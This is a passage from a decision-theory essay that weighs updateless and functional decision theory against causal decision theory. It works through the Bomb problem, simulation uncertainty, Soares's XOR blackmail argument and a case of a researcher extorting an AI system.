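Abram Demski, an AI researcher who defends updateless theories, replies to MacAskill in the comments on the essay. Demski judges a policy by its expected value under the beliefs the agent has before it observes anything. By this standard, taking Left is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. Demski adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite way of putting agents into it. Any procedure that puts agents into Bomb will also put agents in front of a Left box with no bomb, so we should count their outcomes too.

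MacAskill thinks this standard gives absurd advice even in ordinary life. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. He says avocado is the better choice by your earlier beliefs. Demski replies that a policy can assign different acts to different experiences. The best policy by your earlier beliefs is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer, so an updateless agent orders hummus.

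Demski is right about the sandwiches. Your policy for ordering lunch doesn't affect what you like, so following the best policy gives the same result as updating. In Bomb, your policy affects what you are likely to see, so the two give different results. The sandwich reply doesn't address MacAskill's more basic objection. He doesn't find it compelling to judge a decision by how well the agent does in possible worlds that it isn't in. If a trillion trillion real people faced the predictor, the policy of taking Left would save them $100 each, and one would die. Someone who cares about all of them could defend that trade, but in MacAskill's story you are the only person left, so nobody gets the savings.

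*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating the reason for taking Left as cooperation with your past self rather than as part of decision theory, and says this gives exactly the same recommendations in practice. A causal decision theorist could then agree that Left is the worse act and still see why someone might feel bound to take it. But few people would burn to death to cooperate with a past self, especially one who had never heard of the predictor and so never asked them to take Left.

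### If you may be the simulation

If the simulated agent sees a bomb and a note, you can't tell by looking whether you are that agent or the real one. This may be a reason to take Left, because if you are the simulated agent, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real box. A commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that this reason fails for a selfish person. If you are simulated, the simulation ends as soon as you choose, so your choice makes no difference to you. If you are real, Left kills you. The commenter concludes that a selfish person should pay to take Right.

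The commenter observes that an updateless agent can't be selfish in this way, because its goals are about how the whole world turns out, not about which person in it is "me". This may be fine for an artificial agent, whose designers can choose its goals, but many people care especially about themselves. Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes, so the only problem is that they failed to commit. The first commenter agreed but said that someone who hasn't committed can still rationally take Right.

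Suppose instead that you follow CDT and care about the real agent as much as about yourself. Your choice then depends on what you expect of yourself:

- If you expect to pay on seeing a bomb, the simulated and the real agent will both see one, so you are about 50% likely to be real. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if you are simulated and kill you if you are real. You pay.
- If you expect to take Left on seeing a bomb, the real agent will almost never see one, so you are almost certainly simulated. Taking Left keeps the real agent safe. You take Left.

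Whether someone expects to take Left or to pay, that expectation gives them a reason to do it. Someone who expects to pay would need to be more than 99.99% sure of being simulated before switching to Left, whereas the threshold for leaving $1,000 beside a full box was only 0.1%. So the possibility of being simulated makes Left safe for people who would already take it, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to switch.

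### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares offers a more ambitious reply. In his view, all decisions have their effect by making the alternatives inconsistent. A deterministic agent has only one possible output in any situation, so any other act it considers is inconsistent with how it works. Programmers write tax software so that the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer is one that completes the tax return. A decision procedure likewise makes it inconsistent for the agent to choose a worse act. If a predictor has modelled the agent, the agent's decision can also make some *observations* inconsistent.

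Soares's main example is XOR blackmail, the termite letter case. If the predictor is accurate, an agent that would refuse to pay gets a letter only when its house has termites, and an agent that would pay gets one only when its house has none. The agent's choice therefore affects which houses get a letter, but not which houses have termites.

While holding the letter, the agent may not know whether its situation is consistent. Soares says that it should act as if it might be in a world with a letter and no termites, and refuse, because refusing makes that world inconsistent. "Forcing the contradiction never works," he writes, "but it always would've worked, which is sufficient." The predictor has to imagine that world to find out what the agent would do there. When she sees that the agent would refuse, she doesn't send letters to houses without termites.

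The correspondent objects that if you care about your own future and not about other versions of yourself, you should do whatever is best for you once you know what the predictor did. Soares replies that you could commit now to follow FDT in future problems, as he has. He has also made stronger commitments about problems that began in his past. He thinks he could one-box when he sees two full boxes, without any special ritual, because "I want to be the kind of agent that sees two full boxes".

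If an agent wishes to be the kind that sees full boxes, that wish has come true when the boxes are full. The corresponding wish in Bomb is to be the kind of agent that sees no bomb, which already has not come true for an agent that sees one.

### When it has already happened

Whether the thought "this should not happen to me" helps depends on whether the predictor can make mistakes. Suppose she can't, and the simulated agent sees a bomb and a note. A real agent that would take Left on seeing a bomb never sees one. If you see a bomb and take Left, you must be simulated, or something you believe about the problem must be false. Nobody burns if the story is true, so "if I take Left, this isn't really happening" is a sound inference. Taking Left is dangerous only if the predictor isn't perfect after all, so MacAskill's objection needs her to fail occasionally.

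Under the empty-box rule, a perfect predictor likewise never shows an empty box to a real agent that would leave the $1,000 beside it. Under the both-contents rule, this holds only if the agent would also one-box when it sees a full box.

With a fallible predictor, an agent whose policy is to take Left can still find a bomb there, though rarely, whereas an infallible predictor would make this impossible. If the agent then takes Left, it shows that the predictor made a mistake, and it dies. The low probability of a bomb was a good reason to adopt the policy, but it doesn't protect an agent that has already seen one.

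Soares says that his termite argument still goes through if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, which is true when comparing policies. A defender might try to extend the argument to a fallible predictor by considering two cases. If the simulation worked, taking Left is inconsistent with the bomb, so you should take Left. If it malfunctioned, you should pay. Since malfunctions are so rare, you should take Left overall.

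But this uses the probability of a malfunction before you saw the bomb. If you are sure that you will take Left, you can infer from the bomb that the simulation malfunctioned. The defender can reply that you don't control whether the simulation works, so you shouldn't treat your own choice as settling whether it did. This is reasonable while you are undecided. Once you have firmly decided to take Left, you have overwhelming evidence of a malfunction, and your only reason to go ahead is a rule against using that evidence.

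How much an agent would lose by refusing to pay also matters. Soares describes a case in which an honest researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. The researcher can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the system pays $100 million, and releases it only if confident that the system will pay. An FDT agent refuses, but a CDT agent pays, even if it had a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher obtained the code, because rewriting itself would no longer have changed what the researcher read.

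If the researcher is right 99% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $1.5 million on average and a policy of paying costs $99 million. An FDT agent that faces the virus because the researcher made a mistake loses $50 million more than it would by paying. Its position is like that of someone who would take Left and finds a bomb, but it loses much less relative to what its policy saves. Refusing is the better policy as long as the researcher is wrong less than 40% of the time, whereas taking Left is better only if the predictor's error rate is below about 1 in 10,000.
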